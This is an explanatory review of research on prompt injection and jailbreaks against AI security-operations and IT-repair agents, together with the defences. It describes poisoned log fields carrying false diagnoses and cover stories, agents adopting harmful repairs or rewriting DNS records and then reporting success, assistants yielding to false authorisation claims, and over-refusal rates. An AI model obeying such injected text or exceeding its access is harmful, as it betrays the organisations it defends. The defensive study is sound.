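Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a mock analyst program that uses no language model. It decides each case by a fixed formula, using success rates from earlier research on prompt injection, so anyone can reproduce its output exactly without paying for model access. They compared its predictions with GPT-4o-mini's behaviour in all 48 conditions.

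The predictions were poor. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The mock analyst was wrong by an average of 30, 27 and 22 percentage points respectively. Most of the true rates were low, so predicting zero for every condition would have produced smaller average errors of 13, 26 and 13 points.

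The mock analyst's worst error was on direct overrides. It predicted that they would get 92% of undefended attacks labelled benign, because older studies had found them effective, but the real figure was zero. For imitated structure in undefended summaries, its prediction was within one percentage point (95% against 96%), but it underestimated how often that attack would survive the defences. A team that relied on the mock analyst would have focused on blocking direct overrides, which no longer worked, and overestimated how well its defences stopped imitated structure.

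A simulated model can help check that the test software runs and counts correctly, which was part of this one's purpose, but it can't show that an agent is safe, because its answers repeat what its author already believed. Simulated logs are a lesser problem because a test that feeds them to a real model still measures that model's behaviour, although the text may be tidier than real logs.

### Do the results hold for models of 2026?

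Nobody appears to have rerun the 48 conditions on a newer model. GPT-4o-mini was about two years old when the paper came out, and the best models have since become much better at resisting injected instructions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a general benchmark in July. An attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against Luna, a less capable variant of GPT-5.6. The benchmark doesn't consist of security logs, so these rates can't be applied to a SOC, but the spread shows that one model's result is a poor guide to another's. A single attempt against Sol succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but an attacker who writes to logs can usually make as many attempts as he likes.

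The closest test on recent models is in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). It used two Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, in a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. For each alert, the model saw up to 25 log events and some background on the person or machine involved. Its instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data. If the model answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closed.

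Canale began with fixed strings containing orders, much like direct overrides, and ran each case with and without them. When every writable field in the attack's own events contained such a string, Gemini 4 closed no case because of it. Flash-lite closed one, but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. The obvious injections therefore hurt the attacker more often than they helped on flash-lite, which supports the finding that direct overrides don't work on labels. Comparing the runs also shows why the missing control in *Poisoning the Watchtower* matters.

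An adaptive attacker did better. Canale had another model write text for the fields the attacker controlled, check the verdict and try again.

| Model | Attack cases closed with no injection | Remaining cases closed at the first attempt | Remaining cases closed after more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% of 27 | 56% within eight |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% of 24 | 17% within four |

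The injected texts that worked were cover stories. One gave a program a name suggesting that engineers had authorised it for urgent debugging, another made a command look like a routine health check, and others quoted a ticket number. They were similar to false claims of authority, and none contained instructions for the model. The usual defence is to tell the model to treat log fields as data. This doesn't help when the data itself is false, because the model is supposed to consider a program's name when it judges what the program is doing.

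Canale's attacker has some advantages over an outsider with no account. Several fields, such as the path of a running program or the reason given for using emergency access, can be filled in only by someone already inside. The attacker also sees each verdict, which an outsider normally would not. But the first-attempt rates don't depend on that feedback, and an attacker can practise on one model before attacking another. When Canale replayed strings written against the Gemini models on a small model trained for triage, the share of prompts on which the model closed an attack rose from 28% to between 36% and 40%. On a version with further training, the share changed little, from 15% to between 13% and 21%.

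Practising on the real target risks detection, because more than 80% of the adaptive attempts made the model call the case malicious. A closed alert doesn't always mean a missed attack, because one intrusion can raise several alerts. Canale also ran the adaptive attacker against a fuller system, in which fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of seven attacks, but both attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. Seven attacks are too few for a reliable rate.

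Small models also tend to trust text that claims authority, and they are less able to resist injected orders. In April 2026, *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a personal blog post from Wolf Solutions, described a test of models that run on an ordinary computer. The test used 18 log events, eight of them with injected text. An 8-billion-parameter model that Cisco had trained on security data followed all eight injections. Qwen 3.5 9B, the most resistant, flagged four as threats and correctly described some of them as prompt injection. However, it accepted a forged message from a security administrator as legitimate. It also recognised a real exploit by its pattern but rated it harmless, because the attacker had added a comment to the request describing it as a test. Qwen mistook that comment for a description from the logging system.

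Eighteen events are too few to support percentages, and some models changed their verdict when given the same event twice. But the test does show that direct overrides, which failed against GPT-4o-mini, can work against other models. Several of the small models obeyed even the crudest orders, and a few described the injection accurately in their summary before following it. An organisation that keeps its logs in-house may well choose a model of this size.

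Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, also report high success rates. They tested three production models on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them hostile. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. That figure covers four attack goals: hiding malicious activity, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. It therefore can't be compared with the 68% for false authority, and it doesn't show how often a model judged a real attack harmless.

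Karanjai and colleagues also tested a technique outside the four classes. The attacker spreads the injected text over several log entries, each of which looks harmless alone. A filter that checks one entry at a time finds nothing, and the model then reads the pieces together. This succeeded 76.4% of the time. *Poisoning the Watchtower* tested one entry at a time, so it couldn't have revealed this, and its results for sanitising may be too favourable for a system that reads logs in batches. Karanjai and colleagues did combine defences, and 8.4% of attacks still succeeded with input filtering, a stricter prompt and output checks all in place.

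Every rate given here for verdicts and summaries comes from prepared or simulated logs. Real logging systems cut off long fields, rewrite characters and rename columns, which may or may not break an injection. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour of Salesforce at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, catalogues the attacker-written fields that survive into a production SIEM and tests whether text in each one reaches and steers the agents built on top. The abstract lists suppressed detections and decoy investigations among the effects, but gives no success rates.

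## Can injected text make the agent take a harmful action?

Injected text can make an agent take a harmful action, at least when the agent's job is to repair IT systems. In 90% of trials in the best-documented tests, an outsider without an account got such agents to adopt a repair that would have weakened the system. Two researchers presented work on SOC agents in August 2026, but their abstracts include no success rates.

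The 90% figure comes from *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, who work at George Mason University and RSAC Labs, part of the company behind the RSA security conference. They released a first version in August 2025, and the academic conference USENIX Security published the final one in 2026.

### Repair agents and SOC agents

AIOps (AI for IT operations) means using AI to find out why a system is failing and to fix it. An AIOps agent usually starts when an alert arrives, such as one about an unusual number of page errors. It queries logs and other telemetry over several rounds, settles on a cause and proposes a repair. An engineer then carries out the repair, or another agent does it by running commands on the machine.

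A SOC agent works in much the same way, and may read the same web server log.

A repair agent assumes that something has broken, so it looks for advice about a fix. A SOC agent has to determine whether someone is attacking, which should make it more likely to treat odd text as suspicious. The agents in this study could also run any command, including one that installs software, while a SOC agent with permission to respond usually has only a few defensive actions. An attacker who misleads a SOC agent can direct those actions at the wrong target or prevent them, but usually can't get new software installed.

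Pasquini and colleagues argue that their techniques "readily transfer" to AI-driven SOCs, possibly with worse consequences, but they leave testing this to future research. Because of the shared design, the text would probably reach a SOC agent, but it is less certain that the agent would treat it as true.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

The attacker in the study can use only the target's public website or programming interface. He doesn't know which model the agent runs on, which fields the system logs, or whether a person approves repairs. The attack has five stages:

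1. The attacker scans the public site to learn what software it runs, then picks a harmful repair, such as a downgrade to a version with a known security hole.
2. He sends requests that are meant to fail, with his text in every field he can change, because applications often log the input that caused an error.
3. The failed requests also raise an alert, which starts the agent. In the main tests, more than 100 errors in 60 seconds was enough.
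4. The agent investigates the errors and finds text in the log that explains them and recommends the repair.
5. Once someone or something carries out the repair, the attacker exploits the weakness.

The team built a tool called AIOpsDoom to plant the injected text automatically. It records the requests that a site accepts, then sends altered versions with the text in headers, cookies, form fields and the addresses of pages that don't exist. For every 100 requests, the tool left about 75 telemetry records containing the text on a test social network, but only about 5 on a test shop.

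Older attacks on logs often rely on special characters that forge an entry or cut one short. AIOpsDoom's text leaves the log's format intact, so strict formatting rules don't stop it.

In one run on the social network, an agent using GPT-4o checked several metrics before it fetched the web server's logs. One log entry recorded an attempt to follow a nonexistent user, with the attacker's text as the username. In that text, the attacker blamed the page errors on a web server that couldn't handle the site's encryption settings, and recommended adding an outside software source and upgrading from it. The attacker had actually caused the errors by sending a stream of bad requests.

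The agent adopted both the diagnosis and the repair. It also added the web server's exact version, which it had found itself and which was not in the injected text. An engineer asked to approve the repair would therefore see a correct internal detail beside the false diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents do this often and warn that it could help a bad repair get past human review, although they didn't show any of the repairs to human reviewers.

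### A false diagnosis instead of an order

Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its stated goal but defeats the purpose behind it. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut by putting a ready-made explanation and fix in the log. The agent never abandons its task, which is to explain some errors and fix them. The name is a little loose, because an agent in use isn't rewarded for its answers.

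The injected text therefore has to fit the incident. If it mentions page errors, the attacker has to produce them, and the recommended repair has to be a reasonable response to the supposed cause. Details from the scan, such as the name of the web server software, make the text more convincing.

An instruction to disobey is different because it asks the agent to abandon its task for another, which developers train models to resist. For comparison, the team attached a harmful repair to each of ten stock injection phrases, including orders to ignore earlier instructions, appeals from a supposed developer and requests to play a role. They tested each phrase three times on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, with the model's external safeguards off. None succeeded. In 53.6% of runs the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures,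 and in 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else.

This matches Pandey and Bhujang's finding for verdicts that direct overrides failed but false claims of authority often worked. However, the ten phrases came from public collections, so their failure is weak evidence that a carefully written instruction would also fail.

Agents built to carry out attacks seem to have a similar weakness. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) reports that a method of manipulating them without prompt injection worked almost every time.

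### The 180 trials

The team used AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which repair agents maintain realistic applications. They tested all 36 combinations of three applications, two agents, two models and three harmful repairs, running each five times. The ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Flash also supervises its own steps and can take account of past failures. The harmful repairs were adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, and weakening a security setting.

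| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade 93%, software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |
| All 180 trials | 90% |

The hotel application was the hardest to attack because its telemetry exposed only the web addresses of requests. Web addresses can't contain spaces, so the injected text arrived with codes in place of spaces and punctuation. The attack still worked in about four trials out of five. In the shop application, the agent sometimes didn't open any record containing the injected text because there were so many others to read.

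The newer model, GPT-4.1, was more likely to detect that a log entry made no sense, but the attack still succeeded 82.2% of the time against the Flash agent running on GPT-4.1. The same agent and model were also tested without an alert, with the agent inspecting the system for problems. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

An attack counted as successful if the agent's final repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Another model, o4-mini, judged this, and the team found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand. The 90% therefore measures how often agents adopted a harmful repair. Fewer of these repairs would go through where an engineer has to approve them.

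The applications also had no real fault, only the many errors that the attacker had caused, so there was little evidence for any explanation other than the planted one. In a real outage, the agent would also find evidence of the true cause, and the attack might succeed less often.

### Why injection detectors missed it

Pasquini and colleagues put three injection detectors between the system and the agent to check every line the agent would read. Prompt Shields is a commercial service from Microsoft, Prompt Guard 2 is a free model from Meta, and DataSentinel is a research method trained against adaptive attacks. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the injected texts, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless line.

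*LogJack* (2026), which tested injection through cloud logs against agents that debug software, had a similar result. Prompt Shields flagged only 1 of the paper's 32 injected texts, and that one was openly worded as a system override. Amazon Bedrock's equivalent doesn't inspect tool output, so it would not have checked the logs.

Detectors of this kind look for text meant to change what the model is doing. A false diagnosis leaves the agent's task unchanged. It recommends an action, but so do many genuine error messages, such as those that suggest updating a driver or restarting a service. To recognise the attack from its meaning, a detector would have to work out that the diagnosis was wrong, which is the agent's job. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, similarly tell security managers that standard injection defences don't help when the attacker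 exploits the agent's goal.

A cruder check, such as limiting the length and characters of the username field, might do better. It would have stopped the example above, since genuine usernames don't look like sentences of repair advice. It would do less for browser identifiers and web addresses, which are often long and messy in normal use.

### AIOpsShield

The team's own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces all outsider-written text in the telemetry before the agent reads it, without trying to tell hostile text from harmless text.

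Before the agent goes live, engineers run AIOpsDoom against their own application with a harmless marker word in place of the attack. They then search all the telemetry for the marker, since outsiders can write to any field that contains it. For each kind of entry they find, a language model writes a template that separates the outsider's text from the text the application generated. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

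Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield uses the templates to swap each piece of outside text for a label. For example, if a failed login's username contains a false diagnosis, the agent gets only a failed login by "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that someone tried one name forty times. The original entries stay in the log store, where people can read them.

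When the team repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. This result is limited because the same tool found the fields to protect and delivered the attacks. An attacker who found a field the tool had missed would bypass the defense. Defenders have an advantage because they can read their own source code and protect any entry points the tool overlooked.

To test how much AIOpsShield impairs the agent in normal use, the team gave the Flash agent 12 repair tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But on five of the tasks the agent failed every time even without the defence, so those tasks couldn't have shown any harm from it. All 12 tasks also involved just two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither requires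 the agent to know what a visitor typed. The test therefore shows that hiding visitors' text does little harm when the fault has nothing to do with visitors.

### Why a SOC can't simply copy it

In a SOC, visitors are often the threat the agent has to investigate. Suppose a log entry records a request whose address contains a fragment of a database command. If a placeholder such as "Path#31" replaced the address, the agent would learn only that somebody made a request and the server returned an error, so it couldn't tell an attempted SQL injection from a mistyped link.

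Because the labels are consistent, an agent could still distinguish a thousand attempts on one account from one attempt on each of a thousand accounts. But it couldn't tell whether the attacker had used real employees' usernames, which would suggest that the attacker had a staff list.

AIOpsShield also relies on engineers being able to list every entry an application can produce. That is feasible for one application, but a SIEM collects records from laptops, firewalls and cloud services made by many companies, and an update to any of them can change the format. A scan from outside would also miss the fields that only an intruder can write, such as the name of a program running on a stolen laptop. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that AIOpsShield doesn't protect against an attacker who plants a malicious tool or poisons another source the agent reads.

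A partial version might suit a SOC better. Ordinary detection software could scan the raw request and report to the agent that it matched a SQL injection rule, with a label replacing the text itself. But the agent would then receive information only about what the rules had caught, and organisations use language models partly to detect what rules miss.

### A blocked request that rewrites DNS records

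Tenet, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated an attack much closer to SOC work at DEF CON in August 2026. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the attack. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's web firewall blocks and logs. The logged user-agent header contains text disguised as a security scanner's finding about the company's DNS records, which direct its web and email traffic. When a user asks an agent to review the event, the agent "fixes" the records, which can send that traffic to the attacker.

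According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. That may mean only ten runs, all in Tenet's own laboratory. Still, Sonnet 4.6 is a 2026 model, much newer than the ones in the AIOps trials. The injected text told it what to change, so an instruction can evidently work if it looks like part of the job.

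Investigating a blocked request is ordinary SOC work, although Claude Code isn't a SOC agent. The agent needed permission to read the log and to change DNS records. With only read permission, it could have done no more than give bad advice. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable.

Tenet used a second AI session to develop the attack. Each time the target refused, its response showed what wording it would accept, and the second session tried again.

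Another of Tenet's attacks reached one agent through another. Sentry, a service that collects software errors, has its own agent, called Seer. Tenet planted a false error report with a recommended fix. Seer read the report and presented the fix as its own finding. A coding agent that relied on Seer's output then ran the attacker's software. The same thing could happen in a SOC where one agent gathers evidence and another decides, because the second may have no indication that a finding came from text written by an outsider.

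### Tests on SOC agents

Seymour's DEF CON study of SOC agents tests separately whether injected text reaches an agent and whether it changes what the agent does. Separating the two is useful because an injection that never reaches the agent doesn't test its resistance.

Besides suppressed detections and decoy investigations, Seymour lists two other effects. The agent may be unable to reach any conclusion, which the fake system messages in the Gaslight malware seemed meant to cause. It may also make tool calls that the attacker chose, which is plainly a harmful action because it turns the agent's own tools against the organisation.

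The poster is meant to separate realistic effects from theoretical ones, but the abstract doesn't specify which are which or give the number of agents, models or trials. The poster is reasonable evidence that security engineers take attacker-directed tool calls seriously, but it doesn't show how often these calls occur.

Wilson, of Microsoft, took a narrower approach in *The Weight of Evidence*, presented at the same conference. Wilson built a representative triage agent and altered only one piece of evidence per trial, so that any change in the verdict could be traced to that piece. One field under the attacker's control could change the verdict of an agent working alone, and the agent's reasoning stayed coherent. The abstract gives no rates either, but it does suggest that a person asked to approve a harmful action may see a plausible case for it, as an engineer might have with the false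 repair on the social network.

### Containment turned against the defender

An attacker can cause harm by getting an agent to take a routine action against the wrong target. Isolating a machine or disabling an account is a normal response to an attack, but it helps the attacker if the machine is healthy or the account belongs to an innocent employee.

Sumo Logic (2026), which sells a SIEM, describes an agent that can detect suspicious logins to three applications from two locations and offer to suspend the user's access with one click. The agent bases this suggestion on login records, and anyone who knows an employee's username can add failed logins to those records. Many systems already have a simpler form of this weakness, because they lock an account after too many wrong passwords, so a stranger can lock the owner out. With an agent, the attacker can also add text that supports suspension.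 The browser field, for example, might contain what looks like a scanner's finding that the account is already compromised.

Injected text led LevelBlue's model to blame a payroll workstation in its summary. That could at worst waste analysts' time, but an agent with permission to isolate machines might have cut the payroll office off from the network.

Restricting the agent to a list of approved actions doesn't solve this, because the action is on the list and only the target is wrong. *PocketAgents* (2026) restricts its defence agents this way, and acknowledges that poisoned telemetry can still change which machines or accounts look suspicious. Its design also checks that the target appears in the case's telemetry, which would stop an agent from isolating a server it had made up but wouldn't protect a real server whose name the attacker had typed into a log field.

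The attacker has to know the name of a machine or account. Public web servers and remote-access gateways are easy to find, and many companies build usernames from employees' names. Internal machine names are harder to learn, so the systems most exposed to this trick are often the ones whose outage customers and staff would notice first.

Checking a second source would expose many of these frauds. An attacker can use a web server log to claim that the payroll workstation is infected, but writing to the log doesn't start a malicious program on the workstation. If the agent had to find such a program in the workstation's own records before isolating the machine, it would find none. The check is weaker against an intruder who already controls the workstation, since he can create real signs of infection there to get it taken offline.

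Researchers had poisoned the telemetry of automated defence systems before those systems used language models. Pasquini and colleagues cite two such studies, both on agents trained by trial and error to defend a network. In both, the attacker had already broken in. Because language models can read ordinary sentences, an outsider can now attempt a similar attack by putting text in a failed login.

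No one knows how often injected text would make a SOC agent take a harmful action. Mistaken containment is easier to notice than a wrongly closed alert, because a server drops off the network or an employee phones the helpdesk. Staff can usually reverse it within minutes, but an attacker who needed only those minutes could use it to disable the account of the analyst on duty.

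## What do jailbreaks add to the threat?

A jailbreak can get a SOC agent to do something its training or rules forbid, such as copying confidential evidence to an outside account. Most of the injected text described so far needed no jailbreak, because closing an alert or recommending a repair is part of the agent's normal work. Refusals are also a weakness, because a model may refuse an analyst's legitimate request, and attackers now plant text meant to provoke a refusal.

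### Subverting a task and defeating a rule

Prompt injection subverts the task that the application set, while a jailbreak defeats a refusal or a rule. If an agent judges failed logins and is banned from opening employees' private mail, prompt injection could make it misjudge a login, and a jailbreak could make it open the mail.

| | The rule holds | The rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| No injected text | An analyst asks about the failed login and gets an accurate summary | An analyst asks for a colleague's mail, falsely claims that the legal department approved it, and gets it |
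| Injected text in the log | The attempted username includes a note that the login was a scheduled test, and the agent closes the alert | The attempted username includes a request to send the colleague's mail to an outside address, with the same false claim, and the agent sends it |

The dishonest analyst's request arrives through the proper channel, so separating log text from instructions would not stop it. More training in refusal would not stop the note about a scheduled test.

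A jailbreak in a log field works only if the agent treats the log text as a request and then grants it, even though it would normally refuse the same request from an analyst. If the attempt fails in a test, the testers should make the same request from an analyst's account. If the agent grants it there, its rule against such requests is weak, and something other than that rule stopped the attempt in the log.

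### Who could jailbreak a SOC agent?

A malicious insider is in the best position to jailbreak the agent, because an analyst can type to it directly, read its refusal and try again. A jailbreak mostly gives the insider access, since forbidden knowledge is easy to find elsewhere. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report on how attackers use AI, describes an attacker who switched to an uncensored model after another model refused, and the uncensored model did the work. But no outside model can search the company's mailboxes. If the agent can search all of them and the analyst can't, a rule in the agent's prompt may be all that stops the analyst from reading them.

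Agents sometimes have more access than their users should have. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that in several assessments its testers got agents to fetch information or perform tasks that should have been off limits. In one case, an agent fetched data that should have been available only from a company device.

Someone using a stolen analyst account has the same access as the analyst, but first has to learn what the agent can do. Asking the agent may be enough. In one engagement, Mandiant's testers asked an agent for a detailed list of its tools and internal capabilities. An intruder could also ask which open alerts concern his own activity, which needs no jailbreak because any analyst might ask the same question. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some attackers in the Talos study appeared to use AI through compromised business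 accounts and access tokens. They did so to avoid paying for computing power, and Axios mentions no SOC agent among the targets.

An outsider without an account is in the weakest position because he has to put the request and its justification into text the agent will read, and he usually doesn't see the reply.

A successful claim can outlast the conversation. Talos found that a Russian-speaking fraudster had stored instructions in an assistant's memory saying that all targets were "pre-approved" and that the assistant should not refuse on ethical grounds. The claim then applied to every later session. Mandiant's testers similarly used a permission flaw to store a prompt in another user's profile, and the agent emailed that user's private data to the testers at each login. In a SOC where analysts share an agent's saved notes, one false note could also affect colleagues' cases.

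### When a claim of permission is enough

Security teams do many things that would be crimes without permission. Companies hire testers to break into their systems and pay strangers "bug bounties" for reporting flaws. A claim that an attack is authorised is therefore often true, but a model usually cannot check it in a chat.

Talos collected prompt logs from machines where attackers had run coding assistants and chatbots, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Many attackers just claimed to own the equipment, or described the work as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest (where players break into practice systems), and this often worked. Talos's analysts found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

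In one case, a bulk emailer asked whether he could legally send account updates to tens of millions of addresses. The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. The emailer then claimed that the recipients were former users of his own site. The assistant reversed its judgement and invented an explanation for why the dataset names pointed to other companies.

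Models did not always comply. When one user asked for tests on a company's systems, the model asked for the address of a bug bounty programme or a written scope. Another operator's assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Yet in other conversations with the same operator, short claims such as "my own server" preceded password attacks and attempts to get past a web firewall.

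Talos gives no success rate, and its logs come only from people careless enough to expose them. It also couldn't always tell who was lying. One workspace listed which systems were in and out of scope and the payment for each type of flaw, and its owner seemed to be a genuine researcher. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos's Nick Biasini said he found it hard to see how providers could support legitimate testers and still keep criminals out.

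Help Net Security describes a Mandiant test of the same weakness in a company's internal assistant, which managed code repositories and the automated systems that build and release software. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories to that outside repository. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so a list of permitted domains did not stop the transfer.

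The testers' claim was true in a sense, because Mandiant was there to test the assistant, but a thief could have typed the same words. Help Net Security doesn't report whether the assistant refused the request before the testers made the claim, so the claim may have mattered less than the assistant's permissions. Testers can check this by making the request with and without the claim. A SOC agent that can attach evidence to a support case or send files to a malware-analysis service could send data out in a similar way, and it may hold passwords found in logs as well as source code.

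Judging a request by its technical content, instead of by the user's stated purpose, would make such claims less useful. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose five measures:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
- how technically complex the request is
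- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users would ask for it

Critics argue that bans on whole topics restrict defenders too much and that attackers can evade the bans by disguising a request or splitting it up.

Splitting a task across requests is also a problem for content-based rules that consider one request at a time. Talos studied Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that divided each operation among more than a dozen agents, none of which held the full objective. The instructions used neutral verbs, and Talos found little or no evidence of refusals. In a SOC, searching a mailbox, compressing the results and attaching the file to a ticket are all ordinary steps, so a rule against exporting mail has to apply to the whole sequence.

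### How often do models refuse defenders?

A SOC agent also fails if it refuses to examine an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such refusals on real defensive requests, covers 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals.

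The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

An agent that only triages log entries might therefore seldom refuse, while one that has to explain a suspicious script would refuse more often. However, the three models in the study all date from 2024, and their refusal rates varied about threefold: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

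Campbell and colleagues sorted prompts written by students by keyword and found that those with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Because the students wrote their own prompts, part of the gap may come from what they wanted rather than the words they used. A program trained to predict refusals from the keywords did little better than chance, while one that used a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning did well. Removing a few alarming words from an agent's instructions may therefore not reduce refusals much.

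Claiming authorisation seemed to make the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers rewrote the refused prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models refused 50% of prompts that had both a claim and an alarming keyword, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these.

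This is compatible with Talos's findings, in which attackers often succeeded with such claims. Nearly four in five of the students' requests with a claim got an answer, so a claim can raise the risk of refusal and still work most of the time. Talos's attackers also had newer models and could insist over many messages, whereas the students' conversations were single exchanges. Neither study supports relying on a prompt that tells an agent it is authorised. Such a prompt may trigger refusals, and an attacker can write the same thing.

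Figures for recent models are scarcer and less specific. *CT0* (2026) introduces a language model built for security work. It reports that, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model refused 13% of 300 harmless prompts and 81% of 300 aggressive security prompts. The 13% is the better guide to over-refusal, although harmless prompts are not necessarily SOC tasks. When asked to judge its own answers, the model missed about half of its refusals, while a small added classifier was right 96.5% of the time.

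A filter in front of a model can block as many general prompts as the model itself refuses. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an input filter blocked 794 of 7,664 prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. Other researchers had labelled 517 of the blocked prompts benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input-filter blocks. A SOC that compares models therefore needs to test each one through the service it will use, since another service may put a different filter in front of the same model.

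The way refusals are counted also matters, because the same agent could have a much higher refusal rate under one method than another. For BOTS v1, a benchmark of SOC investigations, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a refusal even if the agent tries again and answers correctly. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it counts only refusals that end in failure.

The clearest case with 2026 models comes from a July incident in which an unreleased model, during a test at OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, which it did not name. According to The Stack, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the intruder's control channel. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026)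 quotes the company's complaint that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face moved the work to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. SC Media reports that the investigation covered more than 17,000 actions by the attacking system. Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet such a model before an incident, both to avoid refusals and to keep attack data and passwords in-house.

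Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece, argues that the switch delayed the response and that most companies could not have switched so quickly. It advises SOCs to measure how often models refuse their prompts. It also suggests a gateway that detects refusals and passes those prompts to a smaller, less restricted model that the SOC controls. That would keep an investigation going, but it could also let an attacker send his text to the fallback model by provoking a refusal from the main one. The fallback may be as easy to mislead as the small models in the Wolf Solutions test, so it needs the same tests as the main model.

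### When the attacker wants a refusal

Some attackers now write text that looks like a jailbreak but is meant to make the AI refuse, such as the nuclear-weapons request that ESET found in a script used in Ukraine. Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots* describes a version that first tells the AI it is in an unrestricted mode, then asks it for biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the weapons text in recent malware loaders was probably also meant to provoke a refusal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

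A small test shows how much the result depends on the service around the model. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) examines a malicious package from a wave of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through shared code libraries. The file opened with a prompt about classified weapons documents. Cohen's team at the security company JFrog gave this one file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local installation.

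| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | Blocked in every mode |
| Gemini | Blocked through the programming interface, but detected the malware in the chatbot |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen | Detected the malware and the planted prompt |

In the blocked cases, the team saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted prompt, before the guardrail replaced the analysis with a refusal. Better malware detection would not solve this, because the guardrail acts on the answer after the model has recognised the threat. A test of one file can't show how often this happens, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

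The danger is software that treats a missing verdict as a clean one, so Cohen recommends sending any file the model refuses to analyze to other analysis tools or to a person. Conventional detection still works because it doesn't depend on the model's answer. In this case, the file had an installation script that its supposed purpose didn't require, and it ran a large block of disguised code. Schneier (2026) likewise notes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that the trick mainly threatens systems that send files to a language model first.

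A model may also fail to give a usable verdict without refusing outright. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that two of the stronger models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal when researchers added 1,000 or more false safety notices to a script. The researchers left malformed answers out of the detection rates for different amounts of planted text. Their 99% detection rate for heavily padded files therefore covers only answers that the software could use, and a pipeline that let files through when the answer was unusable would have stopped fewer of them.

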